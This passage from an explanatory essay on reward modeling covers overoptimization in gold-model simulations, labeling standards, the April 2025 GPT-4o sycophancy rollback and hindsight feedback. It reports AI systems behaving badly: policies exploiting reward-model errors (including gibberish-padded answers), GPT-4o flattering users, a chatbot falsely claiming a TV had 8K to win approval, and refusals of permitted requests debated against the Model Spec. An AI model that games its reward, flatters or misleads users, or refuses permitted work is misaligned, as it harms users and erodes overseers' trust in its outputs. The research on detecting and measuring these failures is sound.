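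High accuracy on human labels wouldn't prove that a gold model captures human intent, because a model that had learned the annotators' shared mistakes would score just as well. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of held-out labels from HH-RLHF and a summarization dataset, which the paper takes as evidence of high correlation with human preferences. Annotators often disagree on such data, so 75.2% could be close to the highest achievable accuracy.

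The proxies also resemble the gold model, since both came from the GPT-3 series in the original experiment. If they overrate the same answers, the gold score will keep rising while quality falls, so the simulation probably understates the problem. This makes the observed fall in gold score more convincing. The benefit of larger proxies is less certain, because a larger proxy is also more like the gold model, which may not make it better at predicting human judgments. The trends may well have the same direction with human labels, but there is little reason to expect the same coefficients.

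*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in its own results. Its gold model has 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories, and gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Proxies from the same model family that also skipped the reasoning had an advantage, and the paper acknowledges that shared tendencies may explain part of this advantage. A ranking of proxy designs is therefore unreliable when one of the proxies shares the gold model's design.

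People also contradict themselves, while the gold model gives an answer the same score every time. Experiments with added noise mostly address this objection, because the gold score still rose and then fell. When Dai and colleagues mislabeled 15% of the proxy's training data, the gold score dropped for every training method they tried, but their own method still scored highest. The specific quantities don't carry over to human labels, and a developer with noisy labels will probably need more than 2,000 comparisons before a proxy beats chance. Randomly mislabeling data also doesn't reproduce the mistakes that annotators share.

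A single gold model also has only one set of preferences, so the simulation contains no contested pairs. Suppose 60% of users like short answers and 40% like detail, and training makes answers steadily longer. The first group's satisfaction may peak early and the second group's much later. A single gold curve can't show this. Drawing labels at random from the gold model's probabilities doesn't help, because it treats every split as a near tie rather than a lasting difference between people. Advice to stop training at "the" peak therefore fails, since each group may have its own. A simulation with several gold models, each fitted to a different group's labels, could test how far apart the peaks are.

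The most serious objection is that the gold model may be wrong about the unusual answers that optimization reaches. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-n selection chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 it chose the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With n = 30,000 it chose a wrong answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

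Bukharin and colleagues found larger errors when they attacked the same 70-billion-parameter model that had served as their gold standard. The model sometimes gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. In a sample of about 50 attacks, four human annotators judged 83% successful. The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge, as two LLM judges put it at 71% and 24%.

That 83% exaggerates the danger for an ordinary simulation. In such a simulation, the policy trains on the proxy's scores, so it learns to exploit the proxy's errors and benefits from the gold model's errors only where the two models share them. Attacks on one reward model mostly failed on the others, but Bukharin and colleagues had selected answers that a second model scored low, which excluded errors shared with that model. The gold model's errors are a minor concern early in the curve, where answers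 still resemble the training data, but a larger one at the far end. A curve that fits at 10 nats correctly predicts the gold model's score, but people might have rated those answers higher or lower.

### Checks against people and other judges

Coste and colleagues cite several early RLHF projects, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, as anecdotal evidence that overoptimization happens outside simulations. Systematic checks are harder because they need judgments at many points during training.

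Zhang and colleagues came closest to using human judges. They trained policies on reward models fitted to real human labels and had GPT-4 compare the final answers twice, with the order swapped. Where GPT-4 contradicted itself or declared a tie, three people voted. On 200 HH-RLHF prompts, their method won 31% of comparisons against ordinary reinforcement learning, lost 20% and tied the rest. On 100 summarization prompts, it won 75% and lost 18%. So a method that had reduced overoptimization in simulation also helped outside simulation. But they compared only final policies, so the test can't show whether answer quality rose and then fell during training.

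Their method beat a three-model ensemble by about the same margin as it beat ordinary reinforcement learning, which suggests that the ensemble added little. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, ensembles matched or beat a single model. The evidence against the ensemble is indirect, though, and its members had 3 billion parameters each, compared with 7 billion for the single reward model.

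Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI system, and compared policies at the start of training, after 79 steps and after 158 steps. The table shows Elo ratings calculated from the win rates, where higher is better.

| Training method | Start | 79 steps | 158 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1178 | 1182 | 1164 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 1178 | 1202 | 1195 |
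| Dai and colleagues' method | 1178 | 1225 | 1254 |

The paper describes these results as performance under "human evaluation", but the judge was GPT-4o. It also calls the drop from 1182 to 1164 a severe decline, although the earlier policy won only 52.6% of comparisons with the later one. Even with 500 comparisons, chance could move that figure by more than 4 points. Dai and colleagues' method has a much clearer lead, since its final policy beat the final ordinary policy 63% of the time.

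Bukharin and colleagues trained policies on reward models fitted to human labels and had LLM judges score the answers throughout training. When the reward model's training data included attack examples, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. This supports the idea that a policy's quality peaks under ordinary training, but one of the judges was the same 70-billion-parameter model that had failed under attack.

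*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also includes a small audit with a second judge from the same model family as the gold model, and describes the result as inconclusive. To test whether the gold model's training causes the problem, the paper suggests comparing the gold model with the version it was fine-tuned from, on human-written stories and on the policy's early and late answers.

In a direct test, people would compare answers from the policy when its gold reward peaks with answers from well past that point, without knowing which is which. About 100 comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 60% preference for the earlier answers from an even split, but a 52.6% preference, as in Dai and colleagues' test, would take about 1,400.

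## Whose standard counts: annotators, guidelines or the developer's specification?

Whose standard should count depends on who would be harmed by a bad answer. Users have the strongest claim to judge answers that affect only them. Written rules are a better standard when an answer could mislead the user or hurt someone else. A developer's specification (its written statement of how its AI system should behave) can distinguish these cases, but people and AI systems interpret the same specification differently, so individual judgment still decides many labels.

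Annotators can choose the output they personally prefer, or set their preferences aside and apply guidelines, which are written rules for labeling. A person or an LLM judge can also check which output better fits the developer's specification. A specification describes how the AI system should behave, not how to label outputs, so whoever applies it has to work out what it implies for each pair.

### One pair, three standards

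*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) includes a request for which the three standards can lead to different judgments. A user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Suppose answer A is that paragraph, while answer B promises savings of "up to 50%" and adds that the figure needs checking.

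| Standard | Basis for the label | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' opinions | Seven of ten would rather receive A, because it follows the request | A |
| Guidelines | An answer that presents an unsupported figure as fact loses | B |
| Specification | One principle is to follow the user's instructions, and another is not to help mislead other people | A or B, depending on which principle takes priority |

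Suppose annotators prefer response A, the guidelines favor response B, and the developer's specification gives no label until someone ranks its principles. A reward model that picks A is then right by the annotators' opinions and wrong by the guidelines. If the guidelines overrule popular opinion on 15% of pairs, a reward model that predicts opinion perfectly scores 100% on the opinion labels and 85% on the guideline labels.

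### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. Descriptive annotation collects people's own views, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation has them apply one belief that someone else has written down. A researcher studying how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones.

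To show the difference, the researchers randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | What annotators received | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
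| Control | The prescriptive question with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Lopsided labels don't explain the prescriptive group's higher agreement. The table implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the descriptive group and 71% in the prescriptive one. The control group was also told to apply criteria, but its members agreed no more often than the descriptive group and tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

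The choice also changes what a split vote means. When annotators apply guidelines, a split means that someone misapplied a rule or that the rule has a gap, and the developer can fix either. When they give their own opinions, a split could come from an error or a sincere difference, and the developer needs the tests described earlier to tell which.

Röttger and colleagues warn that when dataset creators don't decide whether labels should survey people's beliefs or encode one belief consistently, the labels do neither. HH-RLHF is a well-known example. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers define "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" by their own intuitions, yet researchers score reward models on those labels as if each pair had a correct answer. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's labelers partly for their agreement with its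 own researchers, which would pull the labels toward the researchers' views without writing those views down for others to dispute.

### Why agreement under a rule doesn't make the rule right

If the guideline is to choose the longer answer, two annotators who count words correctly will agree on every pair. Their kappa will be 1, but their labels won't show which answer is better. The rules for rating television violence that put a home-video show in the same category as a crime drama failed in the same way.

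Annotators who give their own imperfect opinions can predict users' preferences more accurately than annotators who consistently follow a guideline. Suppose users have a clear favorite in every pair, and a guideline picks that favorite 80% of the time. One group of annotators applies the guideline correctly on 95% of pairs. The other group ignores it, and each member independently picks the users' favorite in 80% of pairs.

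| | Rule-followers | Opinion-givers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two annotators | 90.5% | 68% |
| One annotator matches the users' favorite | 77% | 80% |
| Majority of five matches the users' favorite | 80% | 94% |

A developer who looked only at agreement would wrongly choose the annotators who apply the rule. Adding more of them removes mistakes in applying the rule but can't correct a flawed rule. But the advantage of annotators who give their own opinions depends on their mistakes being independent, and a shared preference for confident answers would shrink it.

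Developers can make bad rules easier to find by recording which rule produced each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually keep no such record. Without one, a developer who later decides that a rule was wrong can't tell which labels to redo.

### How much is left to the annotator's discretion?

Even a good list of principles doesn't settle which output is better in every pair. Buyl and colleagues call the latitude this gives annotators "discretion". They compare it to the latitude of judges, who also apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw, but with precedent and review that annotators lack.

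Their method asks which answer each principle favors, taken alone, and sorts pairs into three cases:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other. The principles determine the label.
- *Conflict*: two principles favor different answers. The annotator has to decide which principle matters more.
- *Indifference*: no principle favors either answer. The annotator can choose freely, and the principles can't explain the choice.

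The researchers applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. They used GPT-4o to label which answer each principle favored. The principles conflicted on roughly 15–20% of pairs.

Two measures describe how an annotator uses this latitude. Arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which the annotator goes against the principles. Discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings and averages 50% for random ones. Each annotator's ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to principles instead of answers. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict on 40 pairs of answers and the annotator sides with "avoid harm" on 30, the formula puts "avoid harm" 1.1 points ahead.

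| Source of labels | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy from human labels, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy from human labels, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model (Mistral-7B) | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B policy after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
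| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward models ranked the principles much as the human annotators did. On HH-RLHF, they went against the consensus less often than the annotators whose labels they learned from, probably because training averaged out some of the annotators' random errors. GPT-4o rarely went against the consensus, but this means little because GPT-4o also decided what the consensus was.

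The 28.9% doesn't establish Buyl and colleagues' conclusion that human annotators often use their discretion arbitrarily. HH-RLHF came without a list of principles, so the annotators were departing from a standard that the researchers chose later. A consensus can also rest on a single principle, if the other 20 favor neither response. Ordinary mistakes could account for most of the figure, since about 24.5% of HH-RLHF's labels would be wrong if all its pairs were equally hard.

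They also suggest that RLHF may fail to pass human priorities from the reward model to the policy, because the Llama policy's discrepancy was about the same before training (69.0%) as after it. But they measured the discrepancy by showing the policy two answers and asking which was better. RLHF trains a policy to write answers, not to judge them, so the policy's writing may have changed more than its judgments.

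The finding that principles conflict is better supported, and training has to settle those conflicts. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of training Claude on a constitution (a list of principles), in which the model drew one principle at a time to compare outputs. If each principle is equally likely to be drawn, and three favor answer A while one favors B, A wins three times as often as B. A developer who splits one principle into three similar ones would then triple its influence relative to the others, perhaps without noticing.

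### User ratings against the specification: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

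OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small number of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, had a passage against sycophancy, but none of the pre-deployment tests measured it. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

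The update also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the thumbs signal may not have been the main cause.

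The expert testers weren't strictly applying the specification, so the episode doesn't show that the specification was right and the users were wrong. Some testers worried about tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't listed sycophancy as something to look for. User feedback was also among the signals that OpenAI watched over the weekend before it reversed the update. Users had favored the update when judging a few answers, but the evidence from wider use went against it.

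OpenAI's sycophancy episode shows that a written standard has no effect until someone turns it into a test. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also promised to block launches over qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good, which puts expert judgment above user ratings when the two conflict.

### Do judges agree on what a specification requires?

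Zhang and colleagues tested whether a specification gives clear answers in hard cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversations, and had AI systems write requests that put each pair in conflict. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. They measured disagreement on each scenario as the standard deviation of the models' scores, using whichever value gave the larger one.

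Three LLM judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the whole Model Spec and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. A majority of judges found all five answers non-compliant in 1.1% of random scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. The researchers take such cases as a sign of flaws in the specification, since at least one of five quite different answers should be acceptable.

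The judges often disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68–77% of 5,000 answers, and the judges' kappa was 0.42, about the same as for the experts who compared long research reports. Claude flagged 48.1% of answers as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the most divisive scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. A developer could therefore make the same models look fairly compliant or badly non-compliant by changing how it counts the judges' votes.

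In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in youth slang and emojis, to share with friends, and the model declined. Gemini found the refusal compliant, citing a Model Spec passage that allows pushback when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests as reasonably inferred from the context". Claude found that the refusal broke the Spec, citing another passage that lets users have their own material transformed. In Gabriel's terms, Gemini judged by the user's interests and Claude by her instructions, so the Spec alone didn't settle which reading of intent applied.

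The researchers' own verdicts can be disputed in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, because the Spec calls for presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion and includes an example of helping a tobacco company with a business plan. A reader who gives more weight to the Spec's principles on accuracy could defend the refusal. So when every model fails a scenario, the Spec's wording may be the cause, but the models may also have ignored a clear rule, or the judges may have misread it.

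Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios to provoke conflicts, so their results are weak evidence of how often everyday requests cause such conflicts. *Mind the Gap* (2026) connects these results with the findings of Buyl and colleagues, because contradictions and gaps in a specification leave annotators more discretion in their rankings.

### Does the public agree with the Model Spec?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants didn't read the Spec. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which the ideal behavior is a matter of opinion, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political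 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures people's agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, not with the Spec itself. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training involved human preference data, which probably influenced its reading, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text. OpenAI's staff can say what a passage was meant to require, but they can't do so for hundreds of thousands of rankings, so in practice the standard is an AI system's interpretation. Whether 80% is high depends on how often participants agreed with one another, because that limits how well even a perfect predictor of their choices could score.

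OpenAI changed the Spec in some places where the public disagreed with it, deferred other changes, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. It argued that people who judge one answer at a time don't consider effects at scale, such as targeted political persuasion. That is a fair point about the survey, but it also means the company decides when public opinion counts. OpenAI describes the Spec as an evolving document, so an unchanged reward model that matched last year's version may fail against this year's.

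### The user, a stranger and what the user does next

Even with guidelines or a specification, someone has to judge whether an answer served the person who asked. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own queries, since they know what they meant and often know the subject better than a hired annotator. But nobody checks users' judgments. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks for a preference, and a busy user may click on either. The company can't use planted test questions to catch careless choices, because it doesn't choose what users ask.

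Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins when people judge carefully, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for a careful judge. The user then picks the stronger model with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

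If μ is 0.7 and a user picks the stronger model 58% of the time, η is (0.58 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5), or 0.4. Developers can then train only on labels from users with a high η.

μ and η can't be estimated separately from the votes alone, because a careful user with μ at 0.6 picks the stronger model as often as a careless one (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. Cai and Li therefore estimate μ from a few dozen comparisons that experts have labeled, and assume that it is the same for every user. The method needs many votes from each person. If μ is 0.7 and the developer keeps users who pick the stronger model in at least 7 of 10 votes, only 65% of perfectly careful users pass, and so do 17% of those who click at random. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's plain style will look inattentive, so the filter can remove people with unusual tastes along with careless ones.

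Strangers have a better claim to set the standard when the answer affects someone other than the user. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that send messages for their users and may reveal private details. If an agent reschedules a meeting and mentions a colleague's medical appointment, the user may be satisfied, but the colleague's privacy is at stake. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment partly defines what a privacy violation is, because the same disclosure can be proper in one setting and improper in another. On this view, a large panel of strangers is closer to the right standard than the user is.

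Tamber and colleagues' 599 annotators agreed on the better of two messages 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.606). This probably overstates agreement on ordinary pairs, because the researchers kept only pairs for which a majority of LLM judges picked the same winner. The annotators agreed much less on whether a message left out something relevant (kappa 0.120). Tamber and colleagues attribute this mostly to how rarely annotators marked an omission (16.5% of messages). But the annotators also saw only the two messages, not the records the agent had worked from, so they often couldn't know what was missing. Hired annotators who judge other people's chats have the same problem.

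A developer can also watch what users do next, such as whether they keep the code an assistant wrote or ask the same question again. Behavior is harder to fake than a rating, and it fits the reading of intent as revealed preference. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But its A/B tests already recorded usage patterns, and the results had looked good. A person may return to an assistant out of habit or because it flatters them. Users also can't react to an answer they never saw, so behavior alone can't label a preference pair.

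People may also favor answers for reasons other than quality. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with answers that language models wrote to attract engagement. The models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Readers' votes went more to emotional and vivid answers, and explicit reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes. People may respond differently to a private assistant than to public posts, but a reward model fitted to these votes would learn to favor emotional appeal over explanation.

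### Which standard for which pair?

Annotators' opinions deserve priority if intent belongs to the people an AI system serves, because no rule can replace what those people want. Opinions can also help identify a bad rule, as the gaps over political and sexual content may have done for OpenAI. The main objection is that annotators are too few and are rarely the people who made the request. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of beliefs takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, while most preference pairs have between one and five. Opinions given in a few seconds may also differ from what annotators would say on reflection.

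Guidelines let outsiders read the standard, challenge it and trace errors back to it. But the people who write a rule may leave out those it affects most, and high agreement among annotators can then make a bad rule look sound.

A specification also has the advantage of fixing the target in advance, as Großmann recommends. The strongest argument against it is that a company chooses the standard for its own product, may revise it at any time, and relies on AI systems to apply it.

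Developers can use different standards for different pairs, but they should say which one applies to each. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs, and several judges agree on what the specification requires for 600 of them. The reward model matches the specification on 540 of those 600 (90%) and matches users' votes on 260 of the other 400 (65%). Its overall accuracy of 80% counts all misses equally, but the 60 misses under the specification are mistakes to fix, while many of the 140 misses on users' votes may be differences of taste that no reward model could predict.

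## Would judgment with more time and information be a better standard?

Judgment with more time and information is a better standard when a person labels quickly without knowing something relevant, such as that the answer she preferred contains a false claim. It adds little when people already know the relevant facts and like different things. Developers can also observe only part of this judgment, because they can give someone ten more minutes or show her what happened next, but they can't show her everything she might have learned.

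### What the proposal claims

Under this proposal, a reward model captures a person's intent on a preference pair if it gives the higher score to the output the person would choose after adequate time, information and deliberation. This is close to what Gabriel calls informed preferences.

A person has judged a pair adequately when no further time, relevant fact or argument would change her choice. This definition is better than "enough to choose correctly", which would make the proposal empty. Suppose a user picks a confident answer after one minute, then spends ten minutes looking up its main claim, finds it false and switches to the hesitant answer. If nothing else she could learn would switch her back, the label should favor the hesitant answer. If new facts would keep changing her choice, the pair has no label.

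A judgment reached after careful thought can be evidence of the right answer, as when someone checks a sum, or it can be what makes an answer right. Philosophers who idealize judgment usually mean the second, as the LessWrong discussion *Against utilitarianism* explains. For example, the better of two condolence notes for a particular reader may be the one she would prefer on reflection, with no further fact about which is better.

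### Where the idea comes from

Roderick Firth proposed a version of this standard for ethics in 1952, in which calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, has no stake in the outcome, and is calm and consistent. Peter Railton's 1986 version is about what is good for one person, and the adviser is that person's own fully informed self. The two versions can give different answers about the user who wants a note telling her manager that she is ill. An impartial observer would weigh the manager's interests and might reject the note, while her informed self might just remind her that her contract allows a personal day.

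John Rawls's reflective equilibrium is a procedure in which a person compares her verdicts on particular cases with general principles, revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until they fit. An annotator could label 50 pairs, write down a rule that seems to explain her labels, find the pairs where the two conflict, and change one or the other. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) builds on Rawls's work with a formal model in which a person carefully examines arguments and counterarguments, and explains how to validate such models empirically.

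Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extended the idea to humanity as a whole. An AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they hope to be. According to LessWrong's summary, the system would then look for the desires that converge.

Paul Christiano's essay *Implementing our considered judgment* asks how, given a very powerful prediction algorithm, we could build a function that returns the "right" answer to any question. He proposes using the answer a person would give after a few days' work with access to an oracle that gives her considered judgment on any other question she asks. Because this definition refers to itself, a few days of work can draw on thousands of days spent on smaller questions. Christiano later called a version of this his best way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", while admitting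 that it has plenty of problems.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a person answers a random 1% of the questions and the algorithm predicts her answers to the rest. A developer could similarly send a random 500 of 50,000 preference pairs for careful deliberation. The reward model's accuracy on those 500 would be an unbiased estimate of how well it predicts considered judgment on all 50,000.

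### The argument for it

People already let their later judgments overrule their earlier ones. Someone who preferred a confident answer and later discovers it was wrong concludes that she made a mistake, not that her taste has changed. Considered judgment can therefore correct a label that every annotator got wrong, which a vote among them could not do.

The correction also comes from the person herself rather than from a developer's guideline. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals we use to evaluate someone's life shouldn't be completely alien to her own. The standard also applies to requests with no answer key. For example, a person can reread two condolence notes the next morning and imagine receiving each one.

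### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that a fully informed version of a person may be too different from the real one to speak for her. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable because comparing two lives fairly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, and living one can destroy a person's ability to appreciate the other. After decades of luxury, for example, someone may be unable to enjoy a simple meal as a monk does. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article.

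Railton's standard partly answers this objection, because it is what the informed self would want the actual person to want. An informed self who loves advanced mathematics needn't recommend it to someone who would hate it. For reward models, a better reply is that most comparisons between two answers require very little idealization. A user who learns that a cited paper doesn't exist is still the same person. The objection is much stronger when she is comparing advice on whether to have children or leave her religion.

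A person could also know all the facts and still choose badly. A reviewer in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service replies that full-information accounts aim to explain what makes ordinary people's lives go better, so they don't need a perfect chooser. This defends the definition but doesn't help a developer, who can only observe real choices. For example, a user may recognize flattery and pick the flattering answer anyway. It may help to ask her which answer she would want the assistant to give her in future, because she would then be advising herself, as in Railton's version.

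The verdict may also depend on the order in which people learn things. A patient who reads about the benefits of an operation before its risks may decide to have it, but might decide to wait if she reads about the risks first. Developers can detect this by randomizing the order. If order decides the verdict, considered judgment doesn't supply a single label, and someone has to choose which process of deliberation counts. *On the limits of idealized values* argues more generally that a person's hypothetical selves have no authority over what she should value unless she chooses to give it to them.

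People may never agree, however long they think. A personal assistant can use a separate standard for each user, so it doesn't need them to. But when an answer affects other people, the pair is contested if people still disagree after deliberation. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on convergence, and nobody knows how many desires would remain after dropping those that diverge. People also disagree about what careful thinking involves; for example, one person would consult statistics and another a priest.

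The most practical objection is that nobody ever observes the final verdict, though a developer can still estimate it. *Whose expected value?* (Clifton, 2025) defends a principle called Ideal Reflection, which says that our beliefs should match what we expect an ideal version of ourselves would believe. A developer could similarly estimate an 80% chance that a user would choose answer A on reflection, and train the reward model to predict that probability. The developer can check such estimates only against the slower judgments that people actually make.

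### Does more time change people's judgments?

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected fast and slow judgments of the same questions for *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). In one task, people judged comparisons of quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's statement was true, and could search the web. They gave a probability by deadlines of 15, 75 and 255 seconds for quantities and 30, 120 and 480 seconds for political statements. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments.

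Many people started at 50% and grew more confident with time. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. A judgment's error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (0 or 1), so always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. In the test data, slow judgments had an average error of 0.216 for quantities and 0.242 for political statements. The paper reports these numbers as the error of a model that predicts everyone will give the right answer with full confidence, which is the same calculation. So after up to eight minutes with a search engine, people did barely better on political statements than if they had always answered 50%.

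The design probably understates the effect of deliberation. People didn't have to use all the time they were given, so some "slow" judgments may have taken 30 seconds. Each person also gave the fast judgment first and may have been reluctant to change it.

The researchers also tested whether fast judgments help to predict slow ones. They hid all but 3% of the slow judgments from their most accurate method, a simple regression. For quantities, it kept about 60% of its lead over always predicting 50%, and for political statements it kept about 70%. But the regression ignored the question's text and relied on other people's answers to the same question, so it couldn't predict judgments on new questions, which a reward model must do.

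Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test bed, and Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the web app that collected it as discontinued. A third task asked researchers how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work. This was the closest of the tasks to a preference label, but too few people volunteered. For future attempts, the team recommended tasks in which each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer.

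### Judging advice after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, gave evaluators new information instead of more time. In their main experiment, a shopping chatbot knew the features of three products, while the customer knew only what she needed and had to ask the chatbot about the products. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

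In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest TV with 8K resolution. TVs A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. TV B cost $1,010, but its resolution wasn't specified. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 0.77, the ratio of C's price to A's. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K, so the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, which evaluators give after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, recommended C.

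A language model played the customer and the evaluator during training. One chatbot trained with reinforcement learning on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

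| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the item | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, chance could move the gap in ratings by about 0.28, so the immediate ratings couldn't distinguish the two chatbots. The later ratings differed by more than a point. A reward model that perfectly predicted the immediate ratings would have given the chatbot that misled people about the same score as the other one.

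The evidence that hindsight improves training is weaker than the evidence that it improves ratings, because the training feedback came from a simulated evaluator rather than people. The researchers compared the evaluator with 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it matched the majority every time, but that result is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 72%. The experimenters also assigned each customer a requirement, so one fact settled whether she had been misled, whereas no such fact settles which of two condolence notes is better.

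Liang and colleagues also calculate how far later consequences could change a comparison between two AI systems. If evaluators see N steps of consequences, the difference in measured utility is within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{max} - r_{min})}{1-\gamma}$$

of the true difference, where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and the r's are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards run from 0 to 1, total utility can't exceed 10. After 10 steps, the unseen consequences could still shift the comparison by 3.1, but after 50 steps by only 0.05. Career advice may therefore need years of hindsight, and a recipe one evening.

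### When evaluators see only part of what happened

A person judging in hindsight can also miss facts they never learn. In one of Liang and colleagues' failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the more expensive one. She bought it, and it had adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain.

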